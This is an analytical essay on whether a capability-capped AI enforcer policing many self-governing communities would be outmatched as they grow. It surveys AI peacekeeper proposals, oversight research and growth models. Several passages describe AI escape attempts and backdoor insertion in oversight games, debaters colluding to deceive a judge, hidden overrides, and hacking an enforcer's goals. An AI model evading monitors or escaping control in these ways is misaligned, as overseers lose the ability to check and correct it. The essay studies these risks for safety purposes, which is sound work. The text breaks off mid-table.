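# Whether a capability-capped AI enforcer will be outmatched by the community it polices

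## What a capped enforcer is and why it would be capped

A capped enforcer is an AI system that has the power to detect and stop breaches of a few rules shared by many self-governing communities, and that its designers hold below a fixed level of capability. The idea is part of proposals for the long-term future in which people sort themselves into communities with very different ways of life, on Earth or across other star systems. The shared rules are typically a ban on conquest and a guarantee that anyone may leave their community. A community here includes the AI systems it owns or contains, and it may keep growing richer, inventing things and making alliances while the enforcer's cap stays fixed. Whether the enforcer could still uphold the rules under those conditions is an open question, and very little writing addresses it directly. The relevant work comes from political philosophy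 and a few proposals for AI peacekeepers, most of which focus on other problems.

### Many communities, few rules

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the arrangement its best-known form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Most of the book defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing else. The final part, "A Framework for Utopia", argues for the same state in a different way, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* calls the utopian route. Bader's *The framework for utopia* describes the result as a meta-utopia, meaning a setting for many utopias that is not committed to any one of them.

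Nozick thought no single kind of society is best for everyone, so he proposed a framework in which anyone may found a community and nobody has to join or stay. The communities need not be libertarian. One might restrict which books circulate, and another might not let any member opt out of equal sharing. Nozick expected almost every utopian to find this framework acceptable sooner or later. The exceptions were those he called imperialistic utopians, who would force everybody into one pattern of community and are one reason the framework needs a central authority.

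Nozick gave that authority the jobs of stopping communities from invading and seizing one another, settling disputes that they cannot settle peacefully, and upholding the individual's right to leave. The right to leave is complicated. A person may want to leave after the community has paid for her education on the understanding that she would stay and use it, or after committing an offence for which the community means to punish her. Children also need some way to learn that other places exist. Nozick called the problem of controlling an authority strong enough to do all this difficult and important, but passed over it, saying he had nothing to add to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances. He did think that the form of the authority should stay open to improvement, which is in tension with a permanent cap.

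*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander, works through a similar scheme in more practical detail. A wizard opens up a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. A united government, UniGov, handles what the colonies cannot handle separately. It bans war between them and stops one community from damaging another through, say, carbon emissions, or broadcasting unwanted media at it. Above all, it protects people's ability to leave. Anyone can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out, every child takes a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities, and a community that coerces someone into staying can expect UniGov to burn its city. Alexander's enforcer thus has more to do than Nozick's, and much of its work is inside the communities, in schools and families, where breaches are easy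 to hide.

UniGov's army depends on contributions from the communities. If the communities grow richer and keep contributing the same share of their wealth, the army grows with them. An AI enforcer with a fixed capability ceiling would not become more capable as the communities grow richer.

### Designs for an AI in the role

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a machine with general intelligence "somewhat above the human level", perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to worldwide surveillance, control a very large number of robots, and protect humanity from its own technology while people worked out how to build something better. It would be preprogrammed with strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence, and with a mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten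 its ability to do its job. The nanny would be temporary, with a handover within 200 years.

Goertzel considered an objection close to the problem of the capped enforcer: if someone builds something smarter than the nanny, how will the nanny recognise it and stop it in time? He answered by comparing the nanny to a highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. This comparison holds only while the nanny is much smarter than those it supervises, so it doesn't help with a community that already contains AI systems near the nanny's level. Goertzel's design avoids this case only because the nanny is instructed to stop such systems from appearing. He came close to granting the point when he answered a different objection, about whether AI systems naturally seek power. He made an exception there for cases where someone sneaks past the nanny's defences and creates a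 rival of similar strength.

Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* deliberately makes the enforcer weaker. Turchin argues that a superintelligent nanny would bring back all the control problems it was supposed to remove, so the nanny should be a sort of AI police running on narrow AI, meaning software that performs particular tasks very well but has no general intelligence. It would still have the hard tasks of giving whoever runs it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival or group of rivals could resist, and then turning that lead into global control tight enough to prevent anyone from building a superintelligence. As with Goertzel, the limited enforcer is viable because it also limits the capabilities of those it polices.

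Alignment researcher Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) assumes that alignment works, meaning that AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. It proposes an artificial superintelligence (ASI) limited to keeping the peace between states. The ASI would stop invasions and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary crime to national governments. In Neyman's example, the ASI sees Russia preparing to invade Poland and tells Russia that the attack cannot succeed. If Russia goes ahead anyway, the ASI destroys the weapons without injuring anyone.

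Neyman's night watchman also prevents anyone from building a comparably powerful AI that is not aligned to it. He recognized that countries would resent this, so he says the night watchman "can and should self-improve", or build stronger versions of itself, because a stronger night watchman can safely permit everyone else more capable AI systems. He expects peacekeeping to be fairly easy, since the night watchman will be by far the most capable AI in existence and will make sure it remains so. A fixed cap would rule out the self-improvement on which the whole scheme depends.

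The most recent design is for space colonies. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies how the transition to superintelligence might go, argues that punishment cannot work across galaxies. If someone conquers an occupied galaxy, the neighbours may learn of it only after millions of years, and may then prefer to strengthen their own defences than to punish the conqueror. Enforcement therefore has to be local and prevent offences before they happen. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry an ASI nightwatchman, which would stay in the colony that the probe founds and let no further probe depart without a copy of itself. It would enforce a few rules: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create astronomical amounts of suffering. To do this, it must be able to audit how the colony uses its computing power,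 and probably to monitor every large industrial facility.

None of these designs is quite a capped enforcer over freely developing communities. Goertzel and Turchin limit the enforcer but also keep everyone else from developing freely, while Neyman and Forethought limit the enforcer's job but not its power. Someone who likes the freedom of the later designs and the caution of the earlier ones will be tempted to combine them, which creates the risk that the communities will outmatch the enforcer.

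### What a cap can limit

The designs differ partly because "limited" has several meanings, and a limit of one kind does little about the others.

A cap can limit the intelligence of each running copy of the enforcer, meaning how well it reasons, and so whether it can work out what an unfamiliar machine is for or detect a careful deception. Goertzel and Turchin both limit this.

Another is the number of copies and the resources behind them, such as computers, energy, sensors and ships. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten thousand copies inspect a community's factories and the designers then permit a million. Coverage rises a hundredfold. But if the community has built a factory whose purpose no single copy can grasp, it may well be that the million miss it just as the ten thousand did. (Many copies working together can sometimes solve what one cannot, so the line between quantity and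 quality is blurry.)

Unlike a cap on capability, a limit on scope restricts what the enforcer may do without reducing its power. Neyman's night watchman, for example, has a very narrow remit but no cap on its power. Scope limits can still weaken enforcement indirectly, because an enforcer that is not allowed to enter laboratories will not find what is in them.

The last candidate is self-modification, the system's freedom to rewrite itself. Goertzel's inhibition applies to *rapid* changes in intelligence, so it limits how fast a system improves but not how capable it can eventually become. At 2 per cent a year (an invented figure, not Goertzel's), a system would be about fifty times more capable at the end of his two centuries than at the start. A ban on rewriting also has to cover building successors, since Neyman treats self-improvement and building a stronger aligned version as two routes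 to the same end.

A real capability ceiling must limit an enforcer's intelligence, resources and self-modification together, because limiting only some of these leaves other ways for its capability to increase. An enforcer with fixed intelligence but unlimited copies can flood a community with inspectors. One with fixed hardware can get more out of every machine if it is free to rewrite itself. Even if it may not rewrite itself, its makers can still upgrade it from outside unless the rules forbid that too. The limits also must not rise as the communities grow.

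### Why hold the enforcer down

The simplest reason to cap an enforcer is that a weaker one does less damage when something goes wrong. Forethought concedes that its proposal creates a single point of vulnerability. If all the nightwatchmen were identical, they would share any bug, and together they would have overwhelming power over every settled star. Using different designs would reduce that risk but raise the chance that at least one design is flawed and lets its star system go rogue. Suppose, for illustration, that each design independently has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. A single design then carries a 1 per cent risk of failing everywhere at once, while ten designs carry a risk of nearly 10 per cent that some part of the galaxy has a broken enforcer. A cap would limit the harm a flaw causes, so it looks like an attractive supplement to either choice.

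Capture is a related worry. Goertzel reports the complaint that the people who build the nanny might secretly install an override telling it to obey only them. He replied that an open, international development process would lower the odds. Forethought's essay is more cautious. It argues that no present government should have this sort of surveillance power, because a tool for stopping terrorists can also find dissidents, and that the proposal's own proposers would probably stop supporting it without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only its narrow code. Anyone less confident that such guarantees are possible has a reason to want a weaker machine.

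Another reason to cap the enforcer is that people can check and correct a system they more or less understand. Goertzel thought that creating something massively more intelligent than oneself involved an almost irreducible uncertainty, and that preserving a system's goals through radical self-improvement was a much harder problem than building a mildly superhuman nanny. He accepted the drawback that the nanny cannot make itself dramatically smarter.

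The fullest argument about checking comes from political theory. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds, and examines what happens when that assumption fails. He judges arrangements on six dimensions: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether the governed can correct the governor or shut it down), non-domination, subsidiarity (whether decisions stay at the lowest level able to handle them) and institutional resilience. His test case, which is generous to the AI, is a superintelligence that has a constitutionally bounded task, such as verifying treaties, and at least tries to do what its mandate requires. It operates under human institutions that can suspend or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate.

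On four of the six, Rost finds what he calls structural failures, which come from the gap in capability and persist however one implements the scheme.

- On legitimacy, citizens cannot assess justifications that no human mind can follow.
- On non-domination, he draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom a person is unfree under any master who *could* interfere at will, however kindly the master behaves. A vast capability gap gives the governor that power automatically.
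- Subsidiarity erodes because the AI keeps outperforming everyone, so that legislatures hand it more and each crisis extends its reach.
- Resilience suffers because everything depends on one system.

He thinks better institutional design, such as having several AI systems check one another, might repair the last two. He thinks legitimacy and non-domination need political theory that does not yet exist. He tentatively says that accountability and corrigibility both depend on technical progress.

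More important for the question of a cap, Rost argues that when a governor is far more capable than its overseers, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination fail at once, because all three depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work for themselves. A central bank, by contrast, can be opaque in its reasoning and still answer to legislators, who can change its leadership, so the other checks still work when one is weak.

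Rost's discussion of corrigibility comes closest to an argument for capping, though he does not present it as one. In his account, a superintelligence might accept correction because it truly values doing so, because its architecture makes escape impossible however clever it is, or because it lacks the capability to get around its constraints. He also leaves open the possibility that it reasons its way to accepting correction. He rules out lack of capability because it contradicts his assumption that the governor is superintelligent. Capping drops that assumption and relies on the enforcer's limited capability to keep it correctable.

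Rost considers the objection that a superhuman governor was bound to fail criteria drawn from democratic theory. He fairly replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same criteria, with central banks largely passing on accountability and algorithmic sentencing partly failing on legitimacy. His conclusion is more fragile, as he acknowledges, because it depends on people being unable to follow the AI's reasoning even with full access to it. If they merely lack the tools to inspect it, better tools would fix the legitimacy problem and remove much of the case for a low ceiling. Rost also discloses that he directs an organisation that studies this kind of governance, so he has some stake in the subject's importance.

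A cap would not solve every problem Rost lists, since a single weak enforcer is still a single point of failure. Rost also has humans in mind, whereas a community in the framework could have advanced AI of its own and use it to audit the enforcer. Oversight therefore depends on the capability gap between the enforcer and the communities, including their AI. An enforcer that nobody could check in its first decade might be quite easy to check by its tenth because the communities had become more capable, though this would also reduce the enforcer's lead over them.

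### Outmatching

The reasons for a cap therefore conflict with the requirements of the job. To resist an enforcer that has gone wrong, a community needs strength that it can also use for other purposes. A cap so high that no community could ever resist the enforcer offers little protection against error or capture.

Forethought's essay specifies that the nightwatchman "would maintain a decisive strategic advantage in the colony". Maintaining that advantage depends on the colony's capabilities as well as the enforcer's, and a cap limits only the enforcer's. Forethought's nightwatchman keeps its advantage by watching industrial build-up and making sure that any new ASI in the colony is either aligned to it or unable to interfere with it. Neyman's does so by improving itself, and Goertzel's by suppressing whatever might threaten it. An enforcer that isn't allowed to do any of these things has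 only its initial lead to rely on.

That lead may last if the community stagnates. It may also last if the enforcer starts near technological maturity, when nearly all useful technologies that physics allows already exist and the community has little left to discover. Forethought suggests delaying expansion until near that point, chiefly so that the designers know which dangers the nightwatchmen must guard against. Enforcing some rules may also take less than a decisive advantage, since the margin needed depends on what the enforcer has to stop. But the cap itself provides no assurance either way.

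A community, or a coalition of communities, outmatches the enforcer once it can break a framework rule and the enforcer can no longer stop it. If it never uses that ability, the peace continues and an outside observer sees no change. A community can outmatch the enforcer on one rule but not on another. Holding people captive in a sealed habitat may take far less capability than defeating the enforcer in open war, so a community could become able to deny its members the right to leave long before it could conquer a neighbour. The enforcer can fail either by not noticing a breach or by losing a fight over one.

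An outmatched enforcer has the right goals and could pass every alignment test, but it lacks the means to enforce the rules. It therefore differs from a corrupted enforcer, which has the means but the wrong goals, whether through a bug, a hidden override or a gradual change in how it interprets its instructions. The two failures need mostly different remedies. Formal verification, in which Forethought places some hope, can prove that a program meets its specification, but not that the computers running it will survive an attack by a hostile fleet.

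Outmatching can lead to corruption. A community that has become much more capable than the enforcer may find it easier to break into the enforcer's software and rewrite its goals than to fight it. The enforcer is then corrupted, but only because the community had overtaken its defences. Loopholes are a separate problem. Forethought's essay warns that rogue actors will exploit gaps in a code that is too minimal. Doing so breaks no rule, so even an enforcer of unlimited strength would have no violation to stop.

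## How much capability enforcement needs

An enforcer can be less capable than a community and still make it keep the rules. A customs officer could not build most of the machines that pass through a port, but he can open the containers and hold back anything on his list of prohibited goods. Superior capability doesn't guarantee success either. A national police force is far more capable than a gang of kidnappers and may still fail to find their victim. Comparing overall capability therefore doesn't settle whether a community has outmatched its enforcer, because that depends on what each rule requires the enforcer to do.

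### Four tasks and one ratio

An enforcer has to detect that something is happening, recognize that it breaks a rule, stop it, and survive any retaliation. Detection depends mostly on sensors and access, while recognizing a breach depends mostly on how well each copy of the enforcer reasons. Stopping a breach takes force, or control over something the community needs. Surviving retaliation takes spare copies, protected sites and secure software.

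The enforcer has to succeed at all four tasks to uphold the rule. If it has a 95 per cent chance at each, and the chances are independent, it upholds the rule about 81 per cent of the time. If it is perfect at three of them but recognises an illegal factory only 30 per cent of the time, it upholds the rule 30 per cent of the time, and being better at fighting would not raise that figure.

The required margin, k, expresses the demand as a ratio. Call the enforcer's capability E and the community's capability C. Enforcement of a rule holds while

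E ≥ k × C

To enforce a rule, the enforcer needs at least k times the community's capability. That means equal capability at k = 1, half at k = 0.5, and ten times the community's at k = 10. Each rule has its own k, set by the most demanding of the four tasks.

This is a simplification. Capability is several things, and k can change as the two sides grow. Nobody has measured k for any enforcer. No enforcer succeeds every time, so "holds" has to mean an acceptable chance of success.

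### What moves the margin

Chokepoints, which are places or resources that every offender has to use, lower k. If all starships leave from three launch sites, an enforcer that holds those sites can prevent unauthorised departures without watching the rest of the planet. Existing surveillance also helps, because the enforcer sees a war fleet when there are five hulls in the dock and doesn't have to fight a hundred finished ships. Redundant copies of the enforcer mainly help it survive, because a community that wants to disable it has to destroy every copy before the others can respond.

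Narrow rules give an enforcer less to watch, but even on a short list, some rules can be harder to enforce than others. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman thinks that an invasion would be easy to spot and bioterrorism "a little trickier".

Either side can gain the advantage of moving first. An enforcer that is allowed to act on early signs of a breach can strike while the offender is unprepared, but one that has to wait for proof lets the community choose when and where the conflict begins.

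The enforcer needs a larger capability margin when concealment is easy, because it has to search everywhere for something small, and when a single breach cannot be undone. It can return territory after failing to prevent a border raid, but it cannot make up for missing a weapon that kills everyone. Jordan Stone's *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) lists dangers that might destroy a whole galactic civilisation, including self-replicating machines and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outwards from wherever it began. Stone argues that with perhaps hundreds of thousands of independent actors and a very long time, somebody will almost inevitably set one off unless governance is extremely widespread and effective. The physics is speculative, but the risk from more ordinary weapons also accumulates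 across many actors and long periods.

### When attack is cheaper than defence

The last thing that raises k is attack that takes few resources relative to defence. International relations scholars call the relative resources needed to attack and defend the offence-defence balance. The idea is contested. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, asks whether any meaningful balance of this kind substantially affects how likely or severe wars are. The required margin uses only a narrower version of the balance, which compares the resources needed for one sort of attack with those needed for one sort of defence.

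*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses the term this way. It defines a "ratio-for-success" as the defender's investment divided by the minimum the attacker must invest to expect a given degree of success. When the enforcer is the defender, this ratio is k. If it takes $3 million of attacking forces to beat $1 million of defending forces, k is one third.

The same balance works against the enforcer when it has to attack. Suppose a community is holding people captive in a fortified habitat and the enforcer has to rescue them. If attackers need three times the defenders' strength, k for this rescue is 3. Technologies that make defence easier therefore help prevent conquest, but they also make it harder to enforce the right to leave.

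Garfinkel and Dafoe object to treating the ratio as a constant. If $3 million beats $1 million, it doesn't follow that $6 million beats $2 million. In two simple models, they find that increasing investment on both sides first helps the attacker and then the defender.

Their invasion model has a front with ten points where an attacker might break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates on a few points but needs two soldiers for every defender it meets there, and there is a limit to how many can usefully fight at one point. Call that limit one unit of force, and say that the attack succeeds if one unit gets through in total. With those settings, the formula gives these values (the arithmetic is illustrative):

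| Defending force (units) | Smallest successful attack (units) | k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 5 | none | no attack succeeds |

With 2.5 units, the defender has a quarter of a unit at each point. An attacker who sends a full unit against one point loses half of it and gets half through, so attacking two points is enough. With 5 units, the defender has half a unit at each point, which is enough to stop the largest force that can attack any one point, even if the attacker has a thousand units in reserve.

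This result is hopeful for a capped enforcer because, in the model, a cap high enough to cover every entry point would hold against a community of any size. But the number of entry points has to stay fixed. Suppose the community invents a new kind of vehicle that opens ten more. The same 5 units now leave a quarter of a unit at each of twenty entry points, and an attacker with 2 units succeeds. Neither side's forces have grown, but k has gone from effectively zero to 2.5.

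Garfinkel and Dafoe cite France's Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along part of its eastern border. Germany's war plan exploited the line's gap along the Belgian border. Cost seems to have been a significant reason for the gap, so Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done better if both countries had spent twice as much. In 1944, the Allies deceived Germany into spreading its troops over many possible landing sites, which let them land in Normandy with superior numbers. A community could make an enforcer spread its resources in the same way by making a dozen sites look suspicious.

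The invasion model leaves out reinforcements and treats every point on the front as alike. The basic mechanism survived when these and other assumptions were relaxed. An earlier, much more detailed model by Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, predicts the same pattern.

The second model concerns software. Attacker and defender both search for flaws in the defender's system, and the attacker can exploit a zero day, which is a flaw that only it has found. If the system has ten flaws and the attacker needs one expected zero day, k is 0.9 when the defender has found one flaw. When the defender has found five, k is 2.5, because the attacker has to find only two for one of them, on average, to be unknown to the defender. Once the defender has found more than nine on average, the expected number of zero days stays below one however hard the attacker searches.

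An enforcer that has done half the work of securing itself is thus at the worst point on this curve. A fixed enforcer has a small advantage here, since unchanged software doesn't acquire new flaws and a patient search could eventually find them all. The model assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, perhaps because they use similar AI tools, the defender does better.

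Neither model shows what happens in other kinds of conflict. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that more investment eventually favours defence only where the defender can fully cover the possible routes of attack, which they think is unlikely for missile defence but possible for defence against drone swarms. An enforcer's designers would have to assess whether such coverage is possible for each weapon they expected it to face.

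### Starting from dominance

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the most direct argument that a dominant enforcer could stay in control. It examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to build institutions that last for millions of years. Its section on hostile actors considers a "dominant institution" that starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of AI systems that are reliably loyal to it, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible.

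Loyal AI systems could do all the work the institution depends on, from commanding its army to generating its electricity. A strike couldn't bring the institution down, so opponents would have to do something actively harmful. The institution could also run far more loyal AI systems than there are people or disloyal AI systems, which would let it watch everyone closely enough to prevent catastrophic harm. It would sometimes make mistakes, but a serious attempt to overthrow it would probably take many steps, each with a chance of being noticed, and it could adapt after every mistake it found.

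In the extreme version, one AI watches each person all the time. By one estimate, renting eight A100 chips cost about $10 an hour in 2022, and those chips together probably do at least as much computing as a human brain. That comes to roughly $88,000 per person per year. The same source says the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Another decade at those rates would bring the annual cost down to between $300 and $15,000. Current kinds of hardware are approaching physical limits, so the price may not keep falling as fast, but AGI might also make society much richer and so better able to afford the cost.

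The authors think the institution would need far less than constant surveillance of every individual. It would clearly have to control military power, whether used to attack it or to hold out against it, and prevent escape, because people who left its territory could build a rival civilisation elsewhere. They are less sure whether it would also have to control the spread of certain ideas or technologies. Building enough military strength to resist an overwhelmingly dominant institution would be hard to hide. Destroying the institution would take worldwide destruction, because it could keep copies of everything important in many places. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, since a hack might do worldwide damage in a centralised system that it could not do in a decentralised one.

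This supports the view that k can be low. The watchers in the argument are only about as intelligent as humans, and according to the paper, superintelligence doesn't seem important to the argument. Numbers, access and early warning keep the institution in power.

It gives less support to a capped enforcer, for two reasons. A cap on resources leaves the institution unable to produce as many loyal AI systems as it needs. The dominant institution also stops anyone else from building comparable economic or military strength, but the framework rules may not allow a capped enforcer to do that, since a community can become very rich without breaking any of them.

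The paper adds that an aligned AI may have difficulty monitoring an unaligned AI that is much more capable at some tasks, because it may not understand the other system's intentions or the consequences of its actions. The institution therefore "might have to be on the cutting-edge of AI technology", possibly by banning anything better. A capped enforcer falls behind as soon as a community exceeds the cap. To prevent this, the communities would have to be capped as well, and it is unclear whether the enforcer could do that.

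The paper argues that when the institution tests its own AI systems, testers who are at least as competent as the system can see any flaw that would reveal the test to it, and can recognise a harmful action when it takes one. If the system is more competent, they may miss both. The paper suggests building new systems that are only slightly stronger than individual testers, and having many testers with more processing power check each decision. This might close a small gap in understanding, but the proposal doesn't show that it could close a large one.

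### Testing weaker overseers

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight success changes as the capability gap widens. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something.

The researchers measured general capability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If two players' ratings for the same game differ by 400 points, the weaker player should win about 1 game in 11. A general rating does not translate directly into skill at a particular game, so the researchers also rated each model separately as Guard and as Houdini, based on its wins and losses. They then fitted lines showing how game skill rose with general capability.

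In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to work out which other player is secretly killing them. More capable models played both roles better, but extra capability improved the villagers' detection more than the killer's deception.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a third, the Guard, judges between them without seeing the text the question is based on. On three of the four sets of questions, judges improved with general capability while debaters hardly did. If both debaters make an honest effort to win, their skill partly cancels out. The researchers warn that advanced debaters might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

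In the Backdoor Code game, Houdini inserts a hidden malfunction into a computer program and the Guard inspects the result. General capability helped Houdini more than it helped the Guard, because more capable Houdinis were better at producing backdoors that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot, however, and even the strongest Houdinis did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest Guards.

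Wargames is a role-play about a fictional company close to building AGI. One model plays Houdini, an AI trying to escape, and another plays the Guard, which monitors it. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the escape succeeded. More capable models did better as the Guard, but models playing Houdini did about equally well regardless of capability.

The researchers used the fitted lines to estimate how often "nested" oversight would succeed. In this scheme, a trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker for a still stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed. With the best number of steps and a 400-point gap in general capability between the first Guard and the final Houdini, the estimated success rates were 51.7 per cent for Debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 per cent for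 Wargames. The Debate figure is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

All four numbers are extrapolations. The fourteen models in the study had ratings from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points, so no two were 400 points apart. The calculation assumes that the fitted lines stay straight beyond the data, although in the researchers' theory, skill at a game eventually levels off.

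The estimates are also optimistic for a capped enforcer, because they assume a nested scheme in which the overseer can bring in stronger trusted helpers. An enforcer that may not build anything more capable than itself has to cover the whole gap in one step. The estimates use the number of steps that worked best, so a single step can do no better.

On the other hand, the games leave out most of what makes policing a society feasible. They mainly test whether the Guard can detect and understand what Houdini is doing. The Guard in Mafia doesn't control the only way out or have a million copies of itself to deploy, and retaliation plays little part in the games. The Houdinis were ordinary chatbots prompted to behave badly, and talking about an escape is much easier than carrying one out. A 400-point gap in chatbot ratings also isn't a ratio between two societies' capabilities, so these results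 can't be used to derive a value of k.

The clearest lesson for an enforcer is that the results varied greatly with the rules of the game. Engels and colleagues recommend oversight games that favour the Guard from the start and in which extra capability helps the Guard more than Houdini. Designers of a framework could follow this advice by choosing rules that are hard to break secretly and by giving the enforcer control of the chokepoints before anyone contests them.

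### One enforcer, two rules

The margins can be far apart. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of a thousand communities has its own detachment of the enforcer, and that each detachment is twice as capable as the community it watches.

Enforcing the ban on conquest requires detecting an invasion fleet, understanding its purpose and stopping it. The first two tasks are easy because the fleet is large, takes a long time to build and has no plausible peaceful purpose. Stopping it is the hardest task, but the detachment fights from prepared positions on the only approach to the target, and attackers need three times its strength to get past. So k is one third, and the detachment has six times the capability it needs.

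A ban on making a pathogen that could kill everyone is harder to enforce, because a small hidden laboratory is enough to make one. Suppose a detachment as capable as the community has an even chance of finding the laboratory in time, and the chance of missing it halves each time the detachment's capability grows by that same amount. A detachment twice as capable as the community would then miss one laboratory in four. If ten communities each tried to make the pathogen under those odds, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 94 per cent.

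Because the harm is permanent, the designers want the chance of a miss to be no more than 1 in 1,000 per attempt. That takes ten halvings, so k is 10. But if each of the thousand communities tries once, the chance that at least one gets through is still better than even. To keep the risk across all thousand attempts to 1 in 1,000, each detachment can miss no more than one laboratory in a million. That takes twenty halvings, so k rises to 20. The detachment that had six times the capability it needed for conquest has a tenth of what it needs for pathogens.

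Likewise, the longer enforcement has to last, the more capable it needs to be. Engels and colleagues give a formula for the "control half-life", the time after which there is an even chance that control has been lost for good. If the risk of permanent failure is 1 per cent each year, the half-life is about 69 years. For a half-life of 10,000 years, the annual risk would have to be around 1 in 14,000.

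The designers could try to lower k by finding a chokepoint. Suppose nobody can make the pathogen without a particular kind of synthesiser, and the laboratories that own one account for 1 per cent of each community's activity. The detachment can then ignore the other 99 per cent. If the effort of watching falls in proportion, k drops from 20 to 0.2, and a detachment twice as capable as its community is more than capable enough. k stays at 0.2 until somebody works out how to make the pathogen without a synthesiser, or build one without the enforcer noticing.

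## How growth carries a community past a fixed ceiling

If an enforcer has capability to spare when its designers fix the cap, it will have less to spare each year that the community grows. The surplus might last a few years or forever, depending much more on the shape of the community's growth curve than on the initial size of the surplus.

### Steady growth

Let C₀ be the community's capability when the cap takes effect, and g its continuous growth rate. After t years of steady growth, the community's capability is

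C(t) = C₀ × e^(gt)

The enforcer's capability stays at E. Enforcement of a rule fails once k × C(t) exceeds E, where k is the required margin for that rule. At the moment of crossing,

e^(gt) = E / (k × C₀) = M

M is the initial lead, or how many times over the enforcer meets the requirement at the start. Taking logarithms gives the crossing time:

t = ln(M) / g

If the enforcer starts with a thousandfold lead, it stays ahead for about 230 years when the community's capability grows continuously at 3 per cent a year, and for about 23 years at 30 per cent. These figures are the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, divided by the growth rate. If the community's capability doubles every year, the lead lasts ten years, because ten doublings multiply that capability by 1,024.

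Squaring the enforcer's lead, from a thousandfold to a millionfold, only doubles the time the community takes to catch up. Each doubling of the cap delays that point by the time the community takes to double, however high the cap already was. At 3 per cent growth the delay is about 23 years, but the enforcer would also be twice as powerful if it ever went wrong.

Since k differs between rules, the same enforcer has a different crossing time for each. The imaginary detachment had six times the capability it needed to stop a conquest, so at 3 per cent growth it could enforce that rule for 60 years. With a chokepoint on synthesisers, it had ten times what it needed against pathogens and could enforce that rule for 77 years. Without the chokepoint, it failed even before any growth.

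### A published rate

Three per cent is an ordinary growth rate for the world economy today. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, an analysis revised in May 2026, estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work but technology was otherwise unchanged. It combines US government tables of what each of 398 industries buys from the others with the equipment each industry needs, how fast that equipment wears out, and the cost of the robots and computers that replace workers. From these it calculates the fastest rate at which the whole economy could grow if it reinvested all its output.

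After allowing for poorer ores, renewable energy and construction delays, the growth rate is 0.59 a year with factories at what the analysis calls emergency utilisation, and 0.95 with every plant running every hour of the week. A thousandfold lead lasts about 12 years at the first rate and 7 years at the second. If people consume part of the output, the analysis's illustrative rates are 0.32 and 0.57, and the lead lasts 22 or 12 years.

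Capability must grow a thousandfold to use up a thousandfold lead, which is far outside the range where these growth rates are well supported. The analysis estimates the rising cost of mining only up to an economy ten times its present size. By then, copper miners would be approaching ores so poor that extraction might take a hundred times more energy, or even more, although aluminium could replace much of the copper. The economy would also need several years to shift towards heavy industry before it reached full speed. However, the calculation leaves out new technology beyond automation, which could make growth faster.

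A similar figure comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, US output in the scenario grows by a bit over 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039, despite heavy restrictions. At 80 per cent a year, a continuous rate of 0.59, a thousandfold lead would again last about 12 years. *Plan A by AI 2040* judges annual growth of 30 to 60 per cent more likely, and at those rates the lead would last between 15 and 26 years.

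All of this depends on near-complete automation. In the modest case in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth by 2030. With that added to ordinary growth of 2 per cent, the community would need more than 270 years to close a thousandfold lead.

### Growth that speeds up

Steady growth is not the worst case for the enforcer. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AGI would let an economy turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so that the growth rate itself keeps rising. He illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation, in which an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Applied to a community's capability, with g₀ as the starting growth rate, it is

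C(t) = C₀ / (1 − g₀t)

The denominator reaches zero after 1/g₀ years, when capability would become infinite. The crossing comes slightly earlier, at

t = (1 − 1/M) / g₀

A community whose growth starts at 3 per cent a year reaches the infinite point after 33 years and 4 months. The table compares its crossing times with those under steady growth. All the figures are illustrative.

| Initial lead (M) | Steady 3% a year | Steady 30% a year | Doubling yearly | Accelerating from 3% |
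|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77 years | 7.7 years | 3.3 years | 30.0 years |
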